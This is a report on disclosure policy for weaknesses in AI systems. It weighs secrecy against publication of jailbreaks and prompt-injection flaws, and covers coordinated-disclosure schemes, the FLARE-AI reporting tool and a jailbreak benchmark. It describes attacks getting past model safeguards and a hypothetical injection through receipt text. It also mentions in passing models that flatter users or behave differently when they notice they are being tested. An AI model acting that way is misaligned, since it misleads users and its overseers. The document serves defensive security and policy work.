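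The example supports publication less than Venables implies, because the other provider learned of its flaws from a private report. The public account mattered for providers that Google had not examined and for customers who run similar systems themselves. So the case for publishing depends on how many such parties exist and whether the finder can identify them. It also depends on the weakness being common, such as one that comes from how all language models read text, because companies learn little from a mistake in a rival's own code.

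### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher's design must not need to be kept secret. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that its users can easily change.

Designers should assume that the enemy knows their method, but it does not follow that they should publish the method, or that anyone who finds a flaw should disclose it immediately. Schneier (2002) argued in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that publication is useful when many capable people will examine a design and many others on the same side can learn from the result.

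Applying the principle to AI requires deciding what counts as the key. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider it unreasonable to expect the workings of a defence to stay secret. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, but generally only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh each time can meet both conditions.

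Few parts of a chat model are both easy to keep secret and easy to replace. A developer can keep the weights secret, but replacing them requires retraining the model, and the weights of an open-weight model are already public. Rewriting a filter's rules can take only an afternoon, but users can learn a good deal about those rules by seeing what gets through.

Researchers have tried to add a secret key, mostly for image recognition. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposes using a key to alter each picture before it enters the model. The method is public and only the key is secret, as Kerckhoffs wanted, but changing the key means retraining the model. *Sitatapatra* (2019) proposes building keys into the model, so that an attack worked out on one copy fails on a copy with a different key. A camera maker could give each bank its own key,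 but giving one to every camera that sells for a few dollars would be impractical. Someone with access to one copy could still work out an attack on it by watching its inputs and outputs.

If a developer's safeguards work only while attackers don't understand them, the whole design serves as a secret key. It is a bad key because many employees know it and changing it takes a long time. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) similarly concludes that hiding a model's design makes attacks harder, but that an attacker who adapts can get around the obstacle and the details of a closed model may come out later.

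Cryptographers can build ciphers that stay secure when the enemy knows the method, but no developer has shown that it can do the same for the safeguards of a general-purpose model. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Hiding the details of a safeguard may therefore be worthwhile for the time it gains. Hall and colleagues accept that concealing a design makes more work for attackers if the firm has already built in every protection it can. But they object that firms come to rely on the concealment, which gives them a false sense of security, and that secrecy tends to make systems worse over the years.

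### A defence that outsiders cannot examine

Secrecy makes systems worse partly by preventing outsiders from testing them. Independent re-tests have repeatedly found published safeguards weaker than their designers claimed. Even an honest designer can easily overestimate a safeguard, because showing that it works means showing that no attack gets past it, and the designer can only try the attacks that come to mind. Random testing helps very little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures on purpose.

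The people who re-tested those safeguards had no stake in the original claim, but they needed to know how the safeguards worked. A safeguard that a company describes only in a press release may be just as weak, but customers have to trust the company's claim that it works. Outside testing is routine in cryptography. NIST, the American standards agency, chooses new cryptographic methods through multi-round competitions, and entrants must publish full descriptions of their methods so that anyone can try to break them.

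Hall and colleagues also describe a case in which publication helped even though no patch was possible. Companies and governments used to release "anonymised" records, such as film-viewing histories, believing that nobody could tell whom they described. Some people had doubts, but data holders took the risk more seriously only after researchers identified individuals in data from AOL, Netflix and other sources. Organisations now seem less willing to release such records, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published results reveal about any one person. The demonstrations could not protect people whose records were already out, but they changed what others did afterwards. Publishing an AI weakness that cannot be fixed could at most have the same effect.

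Outside testing doesn't always require full publication. A few skilled testers working under a confidentiality agreement can find many of the same faults, and openness adds little if nobody competent does the testing. Hall and colleagues also concede a difficulty that they think has no good parallel in security. Developers train models to score well on some measure, and once people know the measure, they can learn to game it. A tester might therefore publish a test's method and results but withhold some of the questions.

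### Users and regulators need the facts

Chris Davies argued in 2001 that customers need to know about flaws to choose a safer product. His argument applies to AI, but most people can't evaluate an AI system even with a full explanation, and often someone else, such as an employer or a welfare office, chooses it for them. Hall and colleagues conclude that the public has to rely on inspection by others, much as people rely on certification and regulation when they cross a bridge. Companies have little reason to volunteer information about flaws, because users rarely demand it and the harm from a weak system is often hard to see.

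They ask developers to state what a system does not protect against as precisely as what it does protect against. The developer of the shop's assistant might write: "This product does not reliably distinguish the shop's instructions from text in customers' documents." A buyer could then decide whether to let the assistant issue vouchers, and a regulator could check the statement against complaints.

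Buyers and regulators don't need a working exploit to compare how safe products are, so this argument supports publishing the first two levels of detail and the test results, but seldom more. Regulators can receive the rest in confidence. If only some companies publish their weaknesses, buyers may wrongly conclude that the others have safer products, so the comparison is fair only when all companies face the same tests.

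### Openness with a delay

These writers all accept some limits on immediate publication. Bellovin and Bush would allow a short, reasonable warning period for the manufacturer. Venables wants companies to share a weakness after they have fixed it, and JailbreakBench showed its jailbreaks to leading AI companies before releasing them. Hall and colleagues report that security specialists widely believe disclosure should happen in stages but eventually reach the public. The open position is therefore mostly that weaknesses should eventually become public, and that anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it.

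The *Pitfalls* paper also covers transparency in AI generally, including training data and decisions about people's lives, and it deals with misuse only briefly. It compares misuse of AI with the old dispute over encrypted messaging, which both criminals and dissidents use, but calls the parallels limited. It says the fear of AI causing human extinction has no equivalent in computer security. It also mentions a suggestion by Sam Marks, based on an essay by Jeff Kaufman, that biosecurity may be a better model for AI than computer security, because weaknesses in AI and in biology are hard to fix.

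## The case for restricting what is released

Culp and Ranum wanted less published about flaws in ordinary software, where a patch usually existed. The argument for restriction is stronger where no patch exists, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. They wrote during a dispute over whether developers should release programs that produce convincing text, such as OpenAI's GPT-2. They noticed that both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. For example, a University of Washington team released Grover, a model it had built to write fake news, so that others could study the threat. The team argued that malicious people would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to know the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that such arguments apply as well to AI as to software.

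They ask only whether publishing a finding increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They leave out accidents and the other benefits of publishing science, so a finding that increases misuse might still be worth publishing. They were also thinking mostly of people using AI to harm society, for example by faking voices, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the AI system itself. The same factors matter in both cases, but a factor that favors publishing in one may favor restriction in the other.

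### What attackers gain

Publication doesn't help attackers who would have gained the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, depending on how their skill and resources compare with the researchers', or learn it from other attackers. If attackers share freely, one capable attacker can pass the knowledge on to all the others.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Many never look at research papers, or can't follow them. Some papers contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Even purely defensive knowledge can help an attacker. Grover's makers built a detector for its articles. When they used it to filter out the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering, which is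 one reason not to release it.

It follows that publication helps attackers of middling ability most. The weakest can't apply the finding, and the strongest would probably have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what the researcher publishes:

- If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone extends upwards to include even very capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case".
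- If the publication includes attack code that anyone can run, the zone extends downwards to people with almost no skill. This is the "script kiddie" case.
- A single release can contain several kinds of help. A scientific insight matters most to skilled people who narrowly missed it. Code matters more to the less skilled, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights matter to people who can't afford to train a model.

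Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging the risk of publication by the most capable attackers alone, which is a good answer to the claim that serious attackers already know everything. A hostile state may well employ people who could repeat a piece of AI research, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power. Publishing the exact text of a jailbreak is an extreme case, because almost anyone could use it.

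### Knowledge that is already public

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguishes several ways this can happen. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. Merely showing that something is possible can also encourage others to attempt it.

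An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already published. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to search for the effective ones. Experts who publicly discuss their greatest vulnerabilities do part of that search for the adversary. George Price made the same complaint about Hobbs's lock-picking. In AI, a ranking of jailbreaks by success rate could create an attention hazard even if every jailbreak on it were already public.

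Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices that somebody is trying to hide it may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that sends legal threats over an obscure jailbreak could easily publicize it in the same way.

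Bostrom catalogues the harms that information can cause but does not weigh them against its benefits. Nearly everything that helps a defender could also help an attacker, so calling a finding an information hazard is not by itself a reason to withhold it.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often say that their paper does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because earlier papers have already revealed most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse even when it is true. Every group can say this about the others, so the field may end up releasing something that each group would have preferred to hold back. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do.

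Researchers deciding whether to withhold a finding can reasonably count the chance that attackers will discover it and ignore the chance that colleagues will publish it. The knowledge gets out in both cases, but researchers can agree on rules for their own field and can't make rules for criminals.

The argument works best in a small field whose members watch one another. If nine groups hold back and a tenth publishes, the nine have given up credit and achieved only a delay. This is a problem with jailbreaks, because both hobbyists and academics find them and no professional body covers both groups. It is less of a problem for findings that require special access to a model, because the few people involved can agree on what to release.

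### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge. A publication can give them a useful technical insight or simply warn them of a problem. A warning helps a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but very little when there is one obvious way to misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are the people most likely to make the discovery independently. Firms that build products on other companies' models are less likely to make it themselves.

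If news of a weakness reaches defenders who needed it, the benefit depends on how many more people or organisations start looking for a solution, and on whether one exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be built into the foundations of the system. Sometimes defenders can at least detect an attack, which may be enough to stop or deter it. Any solution then has to reach everyone who is exposed. A company can fix its own website for all visitors at once, but replacing every lock in every building or changing how people behave is much harder.

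Ordinary software does well on almost all of these points. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers might well have found any given one on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is a reasonable argument for publishing software flaws once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

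In other fields, publication does much less to help defenders. Knowledge of how to make a new virus gives little protection if nobody can develop a vaccine, and a published flaw in master-key locks is expensive for building owners to fix. The starkest example is research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing it would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities and protected neither, because a centrifuge design does not help a country build better bunkers.

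Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that are harder to fix than flaws in computer code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate the head of a company over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. An automatic detector might in principle catch such calls, but it would have to listen to everyone's conversations and would sometimes flag real people. Telling the public to be more suspicious may also lead people to stop believing things that are true. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They call the analysis preliminary, and it rests on examples and reasoning, not a count of attacks.

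Shevlane and Dafoe's factors apply differently to different weaknesses in AI systems. A shop can limit the damage from prompt injection without a complete fix, but only if it knows about the problem. If a jailbreak helps someone plan a serious crime, the likely victims can't use its details to protect themselves. The factors therefore support teaching people widely about prompt injection but withholding the exact text of the worst jailbreaks.

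### When secrecy works

Computer security specialists say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire explains this contradiction by asking how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
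|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: each release needs a judgment about who should receive it | Military: keep it secret |
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish it | Public domain: publication makes little difference to security |

Secrecy is most useful against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a hidden minefield cannot learn from the mistake and try again. But attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times and learn something from each attempt, so a secret defence does not stay secret for long.

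The security specialist Dave Aitel objected that software never faces a first attack in this sense, because an attacker can run a copy as often as he likes. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes Swire's reply that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's machine and he has only occasional access to it. The same distinction separates hosted AI models from open-weight ones. Someone attacking a chat model on a developer's servers has to send each attempt to the developer, which can record it, slow it down or close the account. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can make as many attempts as their computer allows, with nobody watching. Secrecy about a safeguard therefore delays attackers longer when the model is hosted, though they may be able to practise on an open model that shares its weakness.

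Swire also argued that secrecy suits an army because it can verify its members and order them to put a defence in place. When a system has many independent users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them act, so disclosure works better. AI has both kinds of defender, since the few large developers are easy to reach but the many firms that use their models are not.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied the same choice for governments that hold information terrorists might want. They are political scientists who thought the American government had become much too secretive after 2001, so the conditions under which they still recommend secrecy deserve some weight. They separate three kinds of information:

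- Organisational information is about how terrorist groups operate. Publishing it helps outside analysts, but it can also show the groups their own mistakes.
- General information, such as data on electricity lines, can help either side discover weaknesses that neither knew about.
- Target-specific information reveals a weakness that the government already knows about.

For general information, Shapiro and Siegel imagine a race in which the government looks for weaknesses to defend and terrorists look for weaknesses to attack. Releasing data speeds up both searches. Release is worthwhile if the government's side, including every academic and engineer who reads the data, searches sufficiently faster than the terrorists do. Shapiro and Siegel expect this to be the usual case, because small underground groups have almost no capacity for research. That assumption is less safe for jailbreaks,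 because the people searching for them include a large and inventive public.

For target-specific information, they recommend secrecy when terrorists probably don't know of the weakness and publishing it would do little to improve protection. If the swabs that airports use to detect explosives routinely missed one class of explosive, an outsider would need substantial research to discover this, so the government should keep quiet about it. By contrast, anyone could see that trains carried dangerous chemicals within blocks of the Capitol in Washington, so secrecy would have protected very little.

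In their model, information that leads to better protection at one site can also push attackers to another site that may be more valuable. Similarly, when the largest AI developers promptly block a published jailbreak, people may use it on a smaller company's model instead.

### A small model

The following model is an illustration, and none of these writers uses it. Suppose a weakness affects many systems, and attackers would cause a loss H by attacking all of them. Let q be the chance that attackers learn of the weakness without publication, and r the share of systems that owners repair in time because of publication.

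If everyone stays silent about a weakness, nobody repairs anything, and attackers hit every system if they find out. The expected loss is qH, where q is the probability that attackers find out and H is the loss if they hit every system. If someone publishes the weakness, attackers are certain to learn of it but can hit only the unrepaired systems, so the loss is (1 − r)H, where r is the fraction of systems repaired. Publication is better when r is greater than 1 − q.

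| q | r | r must exceed | Loss with silence | Loss with publication | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3H | 0.1H | Publish |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3H | 0.6H | Stay silent |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8H | 0.6H | Publish |

The top row resembles a flaw in software that updates automatically. In the middle row, few attackers would have found the weakness on their own and few owners can repair it, so publication doubles the loss. The bottom row has the same poor repair rate, but the attackers probably know about the weakness already, so withholding it mostly keeps owners from protecting themselves. H affects how much harm a wrong choice does, but not which choice is better. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly say that higher potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure in either direction.

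The model leaves out private reports, which can lead to repairs without publication. Suppose a private report to the developer protects half of the systems in the bottom row. The loss without publication then falls from 0.8H to 0.4H, and publication, at 0.6H, becomes the worse choice.

The model also assumes a single attacker who knows either everything or nothing, but a general warning gives away less than working code, and many attackers lie outside the Goldilocks zone. Its figures stay fixed over time, although q will probably rise the longer a secret lasts. It leaves out what designers learn for their next product and the pressure that publicity puts on vendors.

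Finally, it does not account for publication being irreversible. Someone unsure about q and r can wait, learn more and publish later, so uncertainty is itself a reason for some delay, especially when H is large. But attackers may also use that time, and someone who always waits for better figures will never publish.

### The H5N1 papers

The strongest precedent for restricting research comes from biology. In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed many of the people known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ron Fouchier the other at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each team had modified the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

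The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent board that advises the American government, reviewed the papers and recommended in December 2011 that *Nature* and *Science* publish them with important details removed. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that only selected scientists would have received the full information. CIDRAP News, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* that the board worried about bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses. The board's recommendation was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back.

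The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once it had undergone further scientific review and revision.

According to NIH, the board had in the meantime considered new and clarified information in the papers, the views of additional influenza experts, unpublished data on how the disease behaves in populations, and security information. It had concluded that the findings were directly useful to work already under way. Kawaoka told Scientific American, for *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his team had been able to explain how few changes the viruses then circulating would need in one key protein before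 they could spread between ferrets in this way. He wanted his paper published, but if he was right, the work was also a warning to people who monitor bird flu, who would want to know how close it was to spreading among mammals.

The board's March statement, as quoted by the medical news site MDedge, still acknowledged a concern about misuse, and a third of the members voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. NIH accepted the recommendations on 20 April. Even then, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

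Supporters of restriction can point out that two leading journals and two ambitious laboratories delayed publication for months at the request of a board with no legal power. This suggests that a field accustomed to open publication can show restraint. The delay also gave the board time to hear evidence it had lacked in December, and it could not have withdrawn the papers once they were published. Supporters of openness can reply that the board, after a closer look, found more defensive value than it had expected. The plan to tell only selected scientists would also have required someone to identify everyone who needed the details, in every country that monitors bird flu.

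The flu case differs from AI jailbreaks in two ways. Using the flu findings would have required a laboratory and considerable skill, which most would-be attackers lacked, while many jailbreaks require neither. But most jailbreaks could do only a tiny fraction of the damage of a flu pandemic, so a board that reviewed every one would spend nearly all its time on trivial cases.

### Who gets to decide

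Some restrictions need no board or law. *Protecting Sensitive Information* argues that people often resist any limits on dangerous publications because they assume limits must mean harsh controls on speech, when writers could instead exercise more discipline. But whoever holds back information also decides what others may know about a danger, and critics of secrecy have three objections to this.

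Secrecy can hide negligence. Shapiro and Siegel point out that the owner of a chemical plant would not bear all the harm from an attack that poisons a neighbourhood, and so spends too little on protection unless pressured. They cite the large custom-built transformers in America's power grid, which can take months to replace. The industry and the government became serious about stockpiling spares only after many articles had described the problem. In another case, two researchers found weaknesses in the milk supply that were fairly easy to fix, and told officials and the industry months before publication. The health department still tried to block their paper. Shapiro and Siegel observe that the objection made sense only if the department knew the industry had not fixed the weaknesses. An AI developer faces similar incentives when a jailbreak harms people who are not its customers.

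Secrecy also favours insiders. Sharing a secret with selected experts works only if officials know who those experts are and what they need to know. Shapiro and Siegel found that American agencies had largely failed at this after 2001, when they were using more than a hundred labels for information that was sensitive but not formally secret. One local official complained that he often couldn't get the details he needed for emergency planning, and he doubted that withholding them would discourage a terrorist. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats companies' wish to beat competitors as a separate reason for secrecy, and an outsider will often struggle to tell whether a firm is protecting its users or its market share.

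Officials who judge whether secrecy is necessary are often protected from blame by it. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials, mostly from federal, state and local government. About 40% said they gave "a lot" of weight to possible political backlash when deciding whether to share information, and 53% thought backlash very likely if they revealed a weakness that terrorists then attacked. Staying silent carries much less risk for an official, because it is hard to trace an attack to information that was never released. About 60% said that the changes in information control since 2000 had made no difference to safety or made it worse. The respondents were all alumni of one training centre and the survey recorded their opinions rather than measuring attacks, but they had little reason to exaggerate the failings of their own profession.

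In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier concedes that secrecy keeps "dumb" terrorists from learning of weaknesses they could not have found themselves. This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's point about the middle range of attackers. But he objects that secrecy also keeps citizens from judging whether the government's protections work, and that security can't improve without public debate and education. Shevlane and Dafoe partly agree. They note that openness lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing, which they need to know to hold the laboratories accountable, and they want a legitimate process for setting disclosure rules.

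The H5N1 board partly met these objections. It was independent of both laboratories, it published its votes and its reasons, and it changed its advice when it received better evidence. A developer that decides alone whether to reveal a weakness in its own model has none of those checks.

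## The case for telling developers first and the public later

Coordinated disclosure gives a developer an agreed period (the embargo) to fix a weakness before the public learns of it, but the developer can't prevent the eventual disclosure. This works well if developers use the embargo to fix the weakness and attackers don't find it in the meantime.

### What a delay can gain

The small model from the case for restriction shows how much depends on those two conditions. H is still the loss if attackers hit every affected system, and r is the share of systems that owners repair in time. Let d be the chance that attackers find the weakness during the embargo. If they do, they hit every system, because nobody has finished a repair. If they don't, they learn of the weakness on publication and can hit only the unrepaired systems. The expected loss is

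dH + (1 − d)(1 − r)H

Suppose owners would repair 50% of the systems in time if the finder published the weakness immediately, and 90% if the finder told the developer first.

| | d | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | none | 0.5 | 0.5H |
| Delay, and attackers probably won't find it | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.145H |
| Delay, and attackers have an even chance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55H |

The delay avoids about 70% of the loss when d, the chance of discovery, is small, but it is slightly worse than publishing immediately when d is 0.5. On these figures, the two policies break even when d is about 0.44. In general, delay is better when d is less than 1 − r₀/r₁, where r₀ is the share repaired without a delay and r₁ is the share repaired after one. If a delay would produce no extra repairs, this threshold is zero, and waiting only gives attackers more time.

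The chance d also grows over time. If attackers had a 1% chance of finding a weakness in any given week, they would have about an 8% chance over 60 days and a 41% chance over a year. At 5% a week, the embargo would pass the break-even point after about eleven weeks. A deadline is therefore useful even when the developer is working as fast as it can.

The model probably makes delay look riskier than it is, because an attacker who finds a weakness early will rarely manage to hit everything.

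### Standard reports, safe harbours and a coordination centre

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, complained that people reported harms from AI ad hoc, while software security had a well-established process. They proposed a similar process for AI that would also cover problems beyond security, such as bias. Organisers tried the idea at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received a statement of what the model was meant to do, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

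In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, expanded this into a set of requests to developers. Its authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and two companies that run bug bounties, so the proposal had some support among the firms that would have to carry it out. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, the paper calls for standard flaw reports, a safe harbour for researchers and a centre to coordinate disclosure.

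The standard report is meant to let a developer judge a finding quickly. Unlike most software flaws, a bad answer from a language model may not recur on the next attempt, so the report states how often the bad output appears. It also has tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If everyone used the same form, it would be easier to notice when reports about different models describe the same weakness.

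A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith research. Developers' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and a company could read such terms broadly enough to cover ordinary safety testing. The paper proposes that each developer publish rules for testing and commit not to take legal action unless it has evidence that a researcher broke them. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, says her institute had long sought the same protection for people who study online platforms. She adds that the paper recommends that governments favour systems open to outside evaluation when they buy AI.

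The coordination centre would deal with weaknesses that several developers share. A finder often can't tell which products contain a particular model, since companies build models into their services without announcing it. The centre would pass each report to the affected developers, hosting services and government agencies, and later to the public. It would set the length of the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. According to a summary of the paper by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the team also wants outsiders to be able to track whether and how developers deal with reported flaws.

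Telling more developers should lead to more repairs, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the report during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with five recipients and 33% with forty. A centre would need to judge who can repair a weakness and tell the rest later, so some exposed firms would have to wait.

### A report's route through FLARE-AI

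Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI in July 2026 as an attempt to build the reporting part of this system. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more.

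Suppose a programmer at the shop with the voucher assistant discovers that the assistant sometimes mistakes text in a customer's receipt for an instruction from the shop. No customer has exploited this yet, but the programmer suspects that other assistants built on the same model have the same weakness.

The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The programmer answers yes only to the second and gets the questions meant for vulnerabilities. If the programmer had answered yes to the third, the form would have stopped the report and directed them to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence.

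The programmer then identifies the affected system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the finder accessed it, since a model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name. The programmer's form has six compulsory fields and about 30 fields in its longest version, a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail. The programmer can also state when they intend to publish. Recipients called this critical for deciding which reports to handle first, but only CERT/CC's form and one of Google's had asked for it.

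After eight steps, the programmer has a report in a format that other organisations' software can read, along with a list of suggested recipients. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. The programmer decides who receives the report and can download it without telling anyone.

If the programmer chooses CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, the platform the centre already uses to handle software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's staff and a team that specialises in AI incidents review the report. If they think it deserves further work, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and firms that have built the model into their products. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says they can also issue a CVE number and a public vulnerability note, so users also learn of the flaw.

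A CVE entry would suit the shop's assistant because its makers can stop it from issuing vouchers without approval. An entry for the underlying model would be less useful because, as NVIDIA argues, entries help only when they point to something people can fix. CERT/CC could still warn everyone who had built a similar assistant.

Much of this route is still only planned. Zhu and colleagues called FLARE-AI a demonstration at its release, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Longpre and colleagues had tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found. They had not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by keeping no copies, but the recipients still have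 to protect theirs.

An easier form could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the register of software flaws, held a forum in July on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Participants said higher volumes were already adding to the work of sorting, checking and repairing them. If a coordination centre takes three months to open a report, most embargoes will have expired before the developer hears anything.

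### Which weaknesses call for advance notice

Telling the developer first makes sense only for some weaknesses. Transluce generally gives developers notice of security vulnerabilities, but not necessarily of behavioural flaws. It counts a finding as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Ordinary software flaws generally meet these conditions, but only a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards do.

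Most other problems are behavioural flaws, such as a model handling a mental health crisis badly or behaving differently when it notices it is being tested. Telling the developer first does little to help with these. If nobody knows how to stop a model from flattering people, delaying publication by 60 days won't lead to a fix, and criminals gain little from learning about the flaw. The delay would give the developer two months to prepare its public reply while users went on trusting the model's praise.

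Transluce decides case by case, asking whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether silence would help or harm the public. It needs this flexibility because the categories overlap. For example, Transluce lists extremism as a behavioural topic, but a propagandist could deliberately use a model that writes extremist material.

The definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, so it excludes very dangerous weaknesses that have none, even though people would most want to keep those quiet. Transluce covers such cases with its exception for dangerous details, which relies on the argument for restriction.

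The 60-day limit also has exceptions. Transluce and the developer can agree to extend it if the developer is making a genuine effort, and Transluce may tell other developers whose systems could share the weakness. When Transluce tests a system under privileged access, it may have to sign an agreement that overrides parts of its policy, in which case it promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

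### What a public benchmark may reveal

A benchmark publicly compares many systems, so its makers can't simply report a fault and wait for a patch. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry consortium MLCommons handled this in October 2026. The consortium gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests covering eleven kinds of hazard, first in plain form and then with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

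MLCommons published each model's overall grade and how much its safety declined under attack. It also published average results across all eight models for each hazard and each broad type of jailbreak. It withheld the exact prompts, the names of the specific jailbreaks, the code that applied them, and each model's results for particular hazards. Approved auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

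Maple and colleagues treated each publication decision as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic consequence. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also asked whether attackers mainly lacked information or lacked materials. A model that will explain how to make a weapon helps someone who lacks only that knowledge far more than someone who has nothing. MLCommons therefore doesn't expect ever to publish individual models' results on weapons of mass harm.

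Child-safety specialists told MLCommons that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation separately would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to do so in a later version, but only with margins of error. It can't yet calculate reliable margins, because the AI systems that grade the answers make too many mistakes and each hazard has only 24 requests. An inaccurate result could wrongly label a model as dangerous or, perhaps worse, as safe.

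Withholding the prompts also keeps developers from training on them just to raise a score, which is a risk with JailbreakBench's public collection. But buyers can't tell from the MLCommons results which of the eight models is most likely to help with weapons. Outsiders have to rely on whoever is allowed to see the evidence, and by publication the only outside review of the jailbreak code had come from an MLCommons member organisation.

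### What vendors' policies accept

All these proposals assume that the developer will accept a report. Piao and colleagues tested this by studying 264 vendors, taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched each vendor's website, bug bounty platforms and the web for a way to report weaknesses to it. Two researchers separately classified a sample of the passages about AI and largely agreed.

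| Approach | Vendors | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 that actively encourage AI reports, 29 that add AI to an existing list, and 8 that send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Vendors with a way to report flaws but no mention of AI in their own policies |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 with no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and 7 that refuse AI reports |

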